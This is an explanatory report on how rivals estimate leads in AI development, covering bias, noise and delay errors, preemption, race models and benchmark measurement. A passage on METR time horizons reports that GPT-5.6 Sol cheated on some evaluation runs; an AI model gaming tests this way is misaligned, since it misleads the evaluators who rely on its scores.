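# Measuring Who Leads in AI Development, and How Errors Affect Racing and Preemption

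## Why rivals estimate each other's progress, and how estimates go wrong

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments of the countries they work in, make decisions that depend on how far their rivals have got. They rarely know this directly, because a company may keep its best model private for months before selling it, and governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Each side therefore estimates the other's progress from visible signs, such as test scores, release dates, chip purchases, new data centres and intelligence reports. These estimates can be wrong by several months, and the gap between leader and follower is often no larger than that.

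Suppose a developer with a new model believes its closest rival is three months behind, and so thinks it can pause for three months of safety work without losing first place. If the rival is actually one month ahead and keeps moving, the developer will end the pause four months behind. If the rival is nine months behind, the developer could have spent nine months on safety, and customers will get a model with any faults that the other six months of work would have revealed.

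A company's decision whether to slow down also depends on its estimated lead. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate AI research) until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and it lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Neither condition is defined in months. Anthropic would not be bound if it led by nine months but had only weak evidence of that lead, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Estimates of competitors mattered less under the older policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause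 whenever it could not put the required protections in place before the next level of capability.

A government that thinks a foreign rival is about to gain a lasting advantage may also consider sabotage or force. If its estimate is wrong, it may start a conflict over an advantage the rival was not about to gain.

### Companies and states

Companies learn about each other mostly in the open. They can buy access to a competitor's product and test it, hire its former employees, and read what its researchers publish. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists San Francisco house parties among the places where ideas leak. None of these sources gives a reliable view of a model that the competitor has finished but not released. A state can also use spies and satellite images, and it can require companies on its own soil to report what they have, so it probably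 has a much better picture of domestic companies than of foreign ones.

Companies and states differ more in their options than in their information. A company can move a release date, shift staff between safety and capability work, or slow down, but it has no lawful way to disable a competitor's data centre. A state can regulate its own companies, restrict exports of chips, negotiate, or use force. Companies also have a reason to care about rank that has little to do with national security. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more than a follower to improve other companies' safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

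A company and its government may be watching different gaps. For the US government, the relevant gap is between the best American model and the best Chinese one, while an American company may be more concerned with a domestic competitor. A company can be a month behind that competitor while its country is half a year ahead, and the national lead then does little to relieve the pressure on the company.

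A remark by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, shows how finely governments think they need to measure a lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as putting the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China". He concluded that every month counts, though his own estimate spans three months.

### Lead, speed and the three kinds of error

A *lead* is how far one developer is ahead of another, and analysts state it in capability or in months. *Speed of development* is how much capability a developer adds per unit of time. Suppose developer A scores 30 points on some test, developer B scores 24, and both have been gaining 2 points a month. A's lead is 6 points, or three months, since A scored 24 three months ago. If both had been gaining 3 points a month, the same 6-point lead would be two months.

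General AI capability can't be measured directly, so analysts use a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for it, and different proxies can give very different estimates of the gap between rivals. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3% behind the best American ones, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The comparison used scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a Chinese lag of up to nine months. Both figures can be right, because a gap of 2.3 points can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on that test are rising, and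 when the best models are bunched near the top of a test, a small difference in score may hide a large difference in ability.

An analyst who counted only chips would have overstated the US lead over China by about six months. ChinaTalk's essay cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US companies have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of about seven months between released models. IFP attributes most of the difference between the two figures to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

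*Measurement error* is the difference between an estimated lead or speed and its true value. It has three parts, which an example helps distinguish. Suppose A leads B by four months today, and an analyst at A is trying to estimate that lead.

- The analyst's test is full of tasks that A trains for and B neglects. This adds two months to A's apparent lead every time. A constant tilt of this sort is *bias*.
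- Luck in the choice of questions moves each reading up or down by as much as one month. Random scatter is *noise*.
- The scores are three months old. B has been catching up, and three months ago A's lead was five months. The extra month comes from *delay*, the use of old information.

The analyst therefore reports 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months, give or take one. Running more tests reduces the noise, because the average of nine independent readings scatters about a third as widely as a single reading. It doesn't reduce the bias if all nine tests favour A in the same way, or the delay if all nine are equally old. Unlike noise and bias, the error from delay depends on how fast the lead is changing. Old scores cause no delay error if the lead is steady, but if B had been gaining a full month every month, the same three-month-old scores would have made the estimate three months too high from delay alone,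 when A most needed an accurate one.

The real estimates are biased by *deployment lag*, the time between a developer having a capability internally and releasing it, and the size of this bias is hard to measure. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's essay argues that American companies often hold their strongest models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so release dates make the American lead look smaller than it is. The essay adds two months to correct for this, which raises the estimated lead from seven months to nine, and it presents the correction as a personal estimate.

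The deployment lag also changes over time. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. While the pause lasts, anyone who judges Anthropic by its public models is relying on increasingly outdated evidence, and a correction based on last year's lag will be too small.

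Errors in the estimate matter when they change what somebody does. A *false positive* is seeing a threatening advance that is not there, and a *false negative* is missing one that is. The same mistaken estimate can produce either error, depending on when the developer becomes alarmed. For example, a developer that believes it is three months ahead may become alarmed only once a rival has passed it. If the rival is really one month ahead, the developer will miss it, which is a false negative. If the developer instead regards any lead under six months as dangerous, its three-month estimate will alarm it. If its true lead is nine months, that alarm is a false positive.

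American policy does not seem to have a point at which the lead over China is large enough. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in 2026, he wrote that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, beyond an implied preference for more. Qian concludes that the problem is largely psychological and that people confuse resources with capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and a shortage of advanced chips holds back Chinese AI. The electricity figure is accurate but a poor proxy for AI capability. Qian's argument is weaker where it relies on benchmark indices that consistently place China behind, because these indices cover only models that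 someone has been able to test. They cannot rule out a strong model that a developer has kept private, though they give no reason to believe one exists.

The closest thing to a public false positive came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. The chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and commentators announced that China had caught up. 80,000 Hours calls them half right, since almost two years later the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. This gap, measured in late 2026, shows that Chinese models had not overtaken American ones by then, although many people had expected them to. It doesn't show exactly how wide the gap was in January 2025.

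### Three meanings of preemption

A developer or state may be tempted to act first when a rival looks close. Writers call this preemption, but they use the word for three different acts.

In economics, *preemption* means investing or deploying early to forestall a competitor. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. Each firm might prefer to wait, for instance because the technology is getting cheaper, but its rival may then adopt first. With two firms, this threat makes the first adoption happen earlier, until leading and following are equally profitable, because as long as leading is more profitable, the follower has reason to adopt slightly before the leader. If the gain from being first is small enough, however, both firms can wait and adopt late, which is more profitable for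 both.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that under some conditions a firm can preempt its rivals with an arbitrarily small head start. This depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog, or pass the leader without first drawing level. If it can't leapfrog, who is ahead matters far more than by how much, so a small error that puts the wrong firm in front is as serious as a large one.

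The other two meanings are military. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes them by what the attacker expects. A state launches a *preemptive attack* because it believes that the enemy is about to strike and that it is better to strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state launches a *preventive attack* when no enemy strike is imminent, because it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemptive" for both.

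The same confusion appears in the AI literature. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses *preemption* in its title to refer to a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If a state wrecked a foreign data centre because it feared what a rival might have next year, that would be a preventive attack. So would the sabotage that proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme of deterrence between AI powers, want states to threaten.

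Economic preemption depends largely on who is ahead now. Preventive attack depends on where the balance is going, so the attacker has to judge how quickly the lead is changing by comparing two readings taken at different times. A constant bias cancels out in this comparison, but noise increases. If each reading can be off by a month, the estimated change between them can be off by two months.

### What an equilibrium model can show

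Much of the theory of AI races consists of game-theoretic models. Such a model specifies the players, the actions open to each, what each player knows when it chooses, and how much each player values each outcome. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two countries, each of which either races towards superintelligence or observes a moratorium. If both pause, the front-runner's chance of winning is

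P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With no lead the chance is 50%. A lead as large as σ raises it to 73%, and one twice as large to 88%. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much the winner gains over the loser. The safety level is 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 for a country that races.

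A cruder version of the model is simple enough to solve by hand. The countries are level, and a country that races alone always wins. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth 0. The chance that a race ends without catastrophe is 0.85, whether one country races or both do. When W is 0.2, each country expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if both pause. A country that broke the pause would expect 0.85, so pausing together is an equilibrium. Racing together is also an equilibrium, because each country then expects 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, while a country that stopped alone would expect 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. When W is 0.6, pausing together is worth 0.7 and breaking the pause is still worth 0.85, so racing together is the only equilibrium.

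Under these assumptions, two countries that would both prefer a joint pause can still end up racing, even if neither is reckless or mistaken. The arithmetic cannot establish that any actual government puts W at 0.2, and when a game has two equilibria, it does not determine which one the players will reach. The assumptions also vary between models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that all players learn about safety at the same rate, which it lists as a limitation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to an analyst's actual position, since in its model others see a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

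Experiments can partly test the models' assumptions about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster but unsafe kind. Those who were behind chose the unsafe kind more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game lacks the stakes and committees of a real company, so the result suggests that being behind encourages unsafe development but doesn't show how strongly. The participants were reacting to their position in the race, but real developers can only estimate theirs. A developer that leads but believes it is behind may well take the same risks as one that is behind.

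## Choosing what to measure: lead and speed in models of a race

An analyst has to define a lead before measuring it. Some formal models treat it as the difference between two fixed levels of capability, and others as the difference in the number of steps left before a finish line. In a third design, it is the gap between two capabilities that grow at chosen speeds. In a fourth, it appears only when one developer stops and the other continues. The models also differ in how much each developer can see of its rival, though most start by assuming it can see everything that matters.

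### A fixed level for each team

In the simplest models, each team has a fixed capability and chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The best-known example is the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The lead is the difference between two numbers, and there is no separate variable for speed of development.

Each team moves only once in such a model, so no team can react to what another does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the question of whether developers can watch each other therefore doesn't arise. What a team knows before it chooses still matters, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extended the model to teams that are unsure of each other's capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also gives the front-runner a fixed lead, and leaves the players' uncertainty about the size of that lead to future work.

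### Steps left before a finish line

Economists studying patents developed a richer model. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two firms start at known distances from a finish line and take turns choosing how much to spend. Spending moves a firm forward and can't be recovered. The first firm to cross the line takes the whole prize.

Usually only one firm really competes. Suppose ten steps is the most either firm can cover in a single turn without spending more than the prize is worth. Firm A is eight steps from the line and firm B is fifteen. B can't afford to finish in one turn, and if it moves to within ten steps, A will finish immediately. B would have spent its money for nothing, so it gives up at the start, and A can proceed at whatever pace is cheapest. If both firms are within ten steps, the one whose turn it is wins. The same reasoning can be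 repeated for positions further from the line. If turns are very short, then under fairly mild conditions the order of moves matters in almost no positions.

An analyst who knows exactly how far each firm is from the finish line can still predict the wrong winner, because the outcome also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, and how efficiently it turns money into progress. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), a doctoral thesis that sets out the model in full, gives a formula for the case where progress rises with the square root of spending and both firms discount the future equally. In that case, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the line and still make the rival give up.

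These results depend on each firm seeing its rival's position and knowing the rival's costs and how much the rival values the prize. Vickers calls this assumption the least satisfactory aspect of the model. He also considered firms that know the distance between them but not how far away the finish line is, which is arguably closer to the situation of AI developers. He showed that an equilibrium exists in that case but could not describe it.

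Even a short delay in seeing a rival's moves can keep a race going. Vickers describes a version by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in which both firms move zero, one or two steps at the same time, so neither sees the other's current move. A follower two or more steps behind drops out. A follower one step behind, with few steps left, sometimes takes a costly double step, because the leader may have taken only one. As the delay gets shorter, the follower always drops out. Hidden progress therefore hurts the leader too, since it can't safely slow down while its rival still hopes to pass it.

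Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck, so that effort makes progress likely but not certain. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis analyzes a three-stage race of this kind. A firm's effort is its chance of completing a stage per unit of time, and the figures below are for a prize worth 1.

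| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

A leader with one stage left and a rival one stage behind wins about 80% of the time. If it wrongly believes that the rival has drawn level, it will work at a rate of 0.67 instead of 0.38. Because costs rise with the square of effort, it will spend about three times as much as it needs to. This calculation applies the effort rule from the thesis to a wrong reading of the rival's position. The firms in the thesis never make this mistake, since they see each other's positions.

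A player that only wants to stop its rival from winning needs less of a lead than one that wants to win. In a version of the race with no discounting, Vickers shows that this player can do so from well short of the finish line, as long as it is close enough to outdo any attempt by the rival. Neither player then moves, and nobody wins. A government that fears a foreign breakthrough more than it wants one of its own may be in a similar position. But the standstill depends on being able to see the rival start to move.

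### Safe and unsafe development over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies the finish-line design to AI. Its model is evolutionary, meaning that developers copy whichever behaviour has worked well for others instead of calculating the best response. A safe developer pays a cost each round, moves at speed 1 and reaches the goal in W rounds. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, so it needs only W/s rounds, but with probability p a setback wipes out its gains. If W is 90 and s is 1.5, the unsafe developer finishes in 60 rounds.

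Each round brings a small benefit and finishing first brings a large prize. When W is small, the prize dominates. Two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so both would do better being safe if

s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour doesn't always spread when everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. It spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, everyone would be better off if all were safe once p exceeds 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only once p exceeds 78%. Between these thresholds, unsafe development takes over.

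When W is large, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, and safe behaviour becomes the norm. With the paper's figures, a prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a round over 100 rounds but only 0.01 a round over a million, while the benefit of each round is 4. If the risk of a setback is also low, Han and colleagues find that society would gain from more risk-taking. A regulator using this model would need to know roughly how far off the goal is, and who is ahead would matter much less.

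No developer in the model responds to being ahead or behind. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Copiers therefore need to know how their rival behaved, but not how capable it is. The model also includes a chance that unsafe work is discovered and earns nothing that round. In short races, the two thresholds are the same for copiers as for developers that are always safe. In long races against unsafe rivals, copiers do better than always-safe developers when discovery is unlikely and worse when it is likely.

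In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), players don't know how many rounds the race will last. Each round, a safe choice adds 1 to a company's progress and an unsafe one adds 1.5. The company with the most progress when the race stops wins the prize. Any round could be the last, so a lead of even 0.5 may decide the winner.

### Capability that grows at a chosen speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The lead is the difference between the two firms' capabilities. Both firms always see both capabilities, so each can work out the other's speed. If progress becomes visible only after a deployment lag, a firm that breaks a joint slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

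A given lead in capability amounts to fewer months when developers progress faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an index of capability that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and about three to cover the second, because better AI speeds up research. A lead of half the index therefore amounts to about 15 months early on and about three months at the end.

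This also works in reverse. A follower that took the same path exactly three months later would fall steadily further behind in capability, until it trailed by half the index when the leader finished. Analysts could correctly report either a constant lead, measured in time, or a growing one, measured in capability. The figures describe a scenario that mostly uses targets from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and do not measure any real developer.

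Even an agreed unit of months leaves some ambiguity. Gan distinguishes the *calendar lag*, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the *catch-up time*, how long the leader could halt before the follower drew level. They differ because the follower advances partly by its own research and partly by copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

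T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts. Suppose a follower is 6 points behind and gains 1 point a month, 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from its own research. It appears to be six months behind. But δ is 0.8/6, or about 13%, and u is 4, so it would need about 12 months to catch up.

The follower in Gan's main scenario is also six months behind and 12 months from catching up. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, although its calendar lag would still be six months. Someone who looked only at release dates couldn't tell these two followers apart.

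Catch-up time and calendar lag can move in opposite directions. Suppose both sides pause, and the gap in capability stays fixed while their stocks of chips keep growing. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 5.74 months to catch up, down from 12 at the start, but the calendar lag would have risen from six months to 30. A leader deciding how long it can safely pause needs to know the catch-up time, and relying on the calendar lag would make it far too confident.

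### A decision to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm decides only when to stop. Both advance at the same fixed speed until then, and neither can restart. A firm leads only if the other stops first, and its lead equals the extra time it keeps working, so measuring the lead in capability or in time gives the same result.

A firm needs to observe whether its rival is still developing. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that a firm sees immediately when its rival stops, which lets one firm stop and expect the other to follow. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Even a perfect benchmark would help little if it covered only released models, because a firm that has stopped work looks much the same from outside as one that is developing its next model in private.

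### Finding proxies for the variables

The table pairs each variable in these models with its nearest proxy.

| Model variable | Nearest real proxy | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, as a fixed level or a growing stock | Benchmark index | Unreleased models; abilities outside the tests |
| Steps completed, and when | Release date | The deployment lag, which varies between developers and over time |
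| Capacity for research | Compute (chips and data centres) | The split between research and serving customers; diminishing returns; gains from copying |
| Speed of development | Share of research automated | Delays in the work that people still do |
| Value of the prize, or benefit per round | Revenue | Strategic value to a state; expected profits from future models |
| Effort | Staff | Skill; the split between safety and capability work; research done by AI |

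Few of these proxies rise in step with the variable they stand for. In Gan's scenario, quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. A rise in the share of research automated, by contrast, can understate the gain in speed. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go at most twice as fast, but at 90% the limit would be ten times. Revenue is even harder to interpret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so its sales may weaken because the rival has improved, even if the firm itself has not slowed down.

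The right proxy depends on the decision it will inform. Benchmark scores show more directly which released model is better today. Compute is a better indicator of how quickly a follower could close the gap if the leader paused, as the two followers in Gan's model show. Combining the two measures into one overall score would lose that distinction.

### Does AI competition have a finish line?

Some critics doubt that there is a lead to measure. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the space race had a clear end, a flag on the Moon, while AI competition has none. Militaries will keep adding capabilities, and a state could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival. They also argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge spreads. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but competitors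 could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, where much of the advantage lies in manufacturing skill that is hard to copy.

They also argue that developers compete on several dimensions at once, including cost and reliability. This is a serious problem for measurement because the order of two developers can depend on how an analyst weights the dimensions, and more testing won't determine which weights are right. Suppose A scores 80 in coding and 50 in biology, while B scores 70 and 65. With equal weights, B leads 67.5 to 65. If coding counts for 70%, A leads 71 to 68.5.

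Competitors can be under pressure to race even without a finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms earn profits until a disaster occurs, and they still race when the risk of disaster is low enough. A prize can also go to whoever gets far enough ahead, at any point in the race. Vickers models this as a tug-of-war. Once one player is two stages ahead, it is four times as likely as its rival to complete the next stage, and their combined effort is less than a third of what it was when they were level. He thought few economic competitions fit this description, though a contest for military dominance might.

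For measurement, the better reply is to replace "the lead" with a specific threshold. An analyst can ask when each developer will have AI that automates machine-learning engineering, which is where Gan's index starts, or AI that can break into a given kind of well-defended network without help. The lead is then the number of months between the developers' dates, and the analyst doesn't need a scale of general capability. One developer may lead on research and another on cyberattacks, and the analyst can report both.

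A lead can be measured against a threshold without being decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any single step in capability would give a country a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind, since military strength may depend more on large numbers of weapons such as drones. A rival might also steal the better model. Automated AI research is the strongest candidate for an exception, because a system that improves itself could widen its own lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would last, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let the follower catch up.

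In Gan's model, whether a follower's breakout counts as a success can depend on which threshold the analyst picks. In one case, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader then resumes and still reaches the end of the index first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The breakout succeeded if the follower only had to pass the leader's frozen position, but failed if it had to reach the end of the index first.

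## Measuring the gap between released models

To measure the gap between two released models, analysts usually start with benchmark scores, which are easy to find but hard to compare because developers report results on different tests. Epoch AI also notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get almost everything right and the test no longer separates them. To address both problems, Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

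### How the Epoch index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give every model one number for its capability, C, and every benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

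Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. A model with a capability of 1.5 would score 18%, one with 2.0 would score 50%, and one with 2.5 would score 82%. The curve then flattens, so a model with 3.0 would score 95% and one with 3.5 would score 99%. When Ho and colleagues made their estimates, the best models were gaining roughly half a unit of capability a year. On this benchmark, that gain would add 32 percentage points in the middle of the curve, from 2.0 to 2.5, and about 4 near the top, from 3.0 to 3.5.

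Analysts can work out models' capabilities and tests' difficulties when the tests have models in common. If tests P and Q both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 73% on P and 50% on Q, then A's capability is one unit above P's difficulty and equal to Q's, so Q must be one unit harder than P. Model B has taken only Q and scored 73%, so it is one unit more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on P. Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values that came closest to reproducing them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with three or fewer results.

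The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predictions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, an assumption that Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A lead on the index is therefore an average over many skills, and its size depends on which tests Epoch includes. Google DeepMind, one of the developers the index ranks, funded the original paper and supplied two of its five authors, though Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

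### From points to months

To turn a gap in points into a gap in time, an analyst needs to know how fast the leader's scores are rising:

months = 12 × gap ÷ points gained per year.

If A is 5 points ahead of B and the best models gain 15 points a year, A leads by 4 months.

Suppose that each score has a standard error of 2 points. The standard error is the typical size of the random error, and an estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth. The gap is less certain than either score because both scores may be off. If the errors are independent, the gap's standard error is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, or 2.3 months. If they also follow a bell curve, there is about a 4% chance that B is the better model. The analyst can be fairly sure that A is ahead, but not by how much, since the 95% interval for the lead runs from just below zero to about eight and a half months.

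The 2-point error used as an illustration is realistic. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for almost every model. In its data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. These intervals imply standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.5 points. The gap is 5.2 points, or 4.4 months of progress at Epoch's current estimate of 14 points a year, with a standard error of 2.1 months. The chance that Kimi K3 is really the better model is about 2%.

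This calculation treats the two errors as independent, and they probably aren't. Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150, and the intervals tend to be wider for models that score further from it. GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, has an interval of about 1.1 points either side, compared with 3.2 for Claude Fable 5. Some of the extra width may come from uncertainty about how far the whole scale stretches above GPT-5. That error would move both models up or down together, so the uncertainty in the gap between them may be less than 2.1 months.

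Progress has also sped up since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that the best models gained 6 points a year before then and have gained 14 a year since. A 5-point gap amounts to 10 months of progress at the old rate and a little over 4 at the new one.

Models also arrive in jumps, so there is usually no earlier American model with exactly the same score as a new Chinese one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this. Applied to Epoch's data for Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, they give these results:

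- The first American model with a higher score was GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. Counting from that date gives a lag of 4.4 months.
- Among the models that topped the index when they came out, the closest one below Kimi K3 was GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February. Counting from there gives 5.3 months.
- A straight line through the scores of the leading models reaches Kimi K3's score around 10 February, which gives 5.1 months.

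scaling01 prefers the line. In this case the choice changes the answer by less than a month, but it would matter more if the leader's releases were further apart. All three figures are calendar lags, in Gan's sense, and don't show how long Moonshot would need to catch up if American developers stopped.

### Task horizons as a measure of lead

METR, a research group that tests AI systems on long tasks, measures capability in a more familiar unit. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, tries a model on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. Horizons have grown exponentially, so an analyst comparing two of them counts doublings:

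months = doubling time × log₂(A's horizon ÷ B's horizon).

If A's horizon is 8 hours and B's is 2 hours, A is two doublings ahead. If horizons double every 4 months, A leads by 8 months.

The errors are much larger than on the index. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, which is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve, this interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 months for one model and 3.9 months for the gap between two models measured equally well. A model measured as four months ahead would then have about a 15% chance of actually being behind, compared with 4% in the example with index scores. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements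 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

How evaluators score cheating can make an even bigger difference. METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours), which differ in how METR scored the runs where the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. The highest figure is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress. More testing wouldn't settle which figure to use, because a run where the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating.

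The two measures broadly agree on the trend. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons and found that capability explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By their formula, a year of progress at the frontier multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months. An analyst can therefore use index scores to roughly estimate the horizon of a model that METR has not tested. The estimate will be least accurate for a developer whose models have an unusual mix of skills.

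### Why test scores mislead

Saturated tests make rivals look closer than they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including three of school-competition mathematics. All four models compared scored between 90% and 100% on the mathematics, and DeepSeek beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three tests. But on a set of hard cybersecurity challenges, DeepSeek scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. Adding questions of the same difficulty would not have made the mathematics tests much more useful. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty distinguishes models well near one level of capability but hardly at all elsewhere. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

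Faulty questions also hide differences between models, because a model gains no points for a correct answer that is marked wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and issued a corrected version in June 2026.

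Models may also have trained on the test questions, which distorts the measured lead only if one side has done more of it than the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. If DeepSeek trained on the public problems, that could explain why the gap was about three times as wide on the private test. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, so DeepSeek's drop is weak evidence that it trained on the public problems. PortBench may instead require a skill that both models lack.

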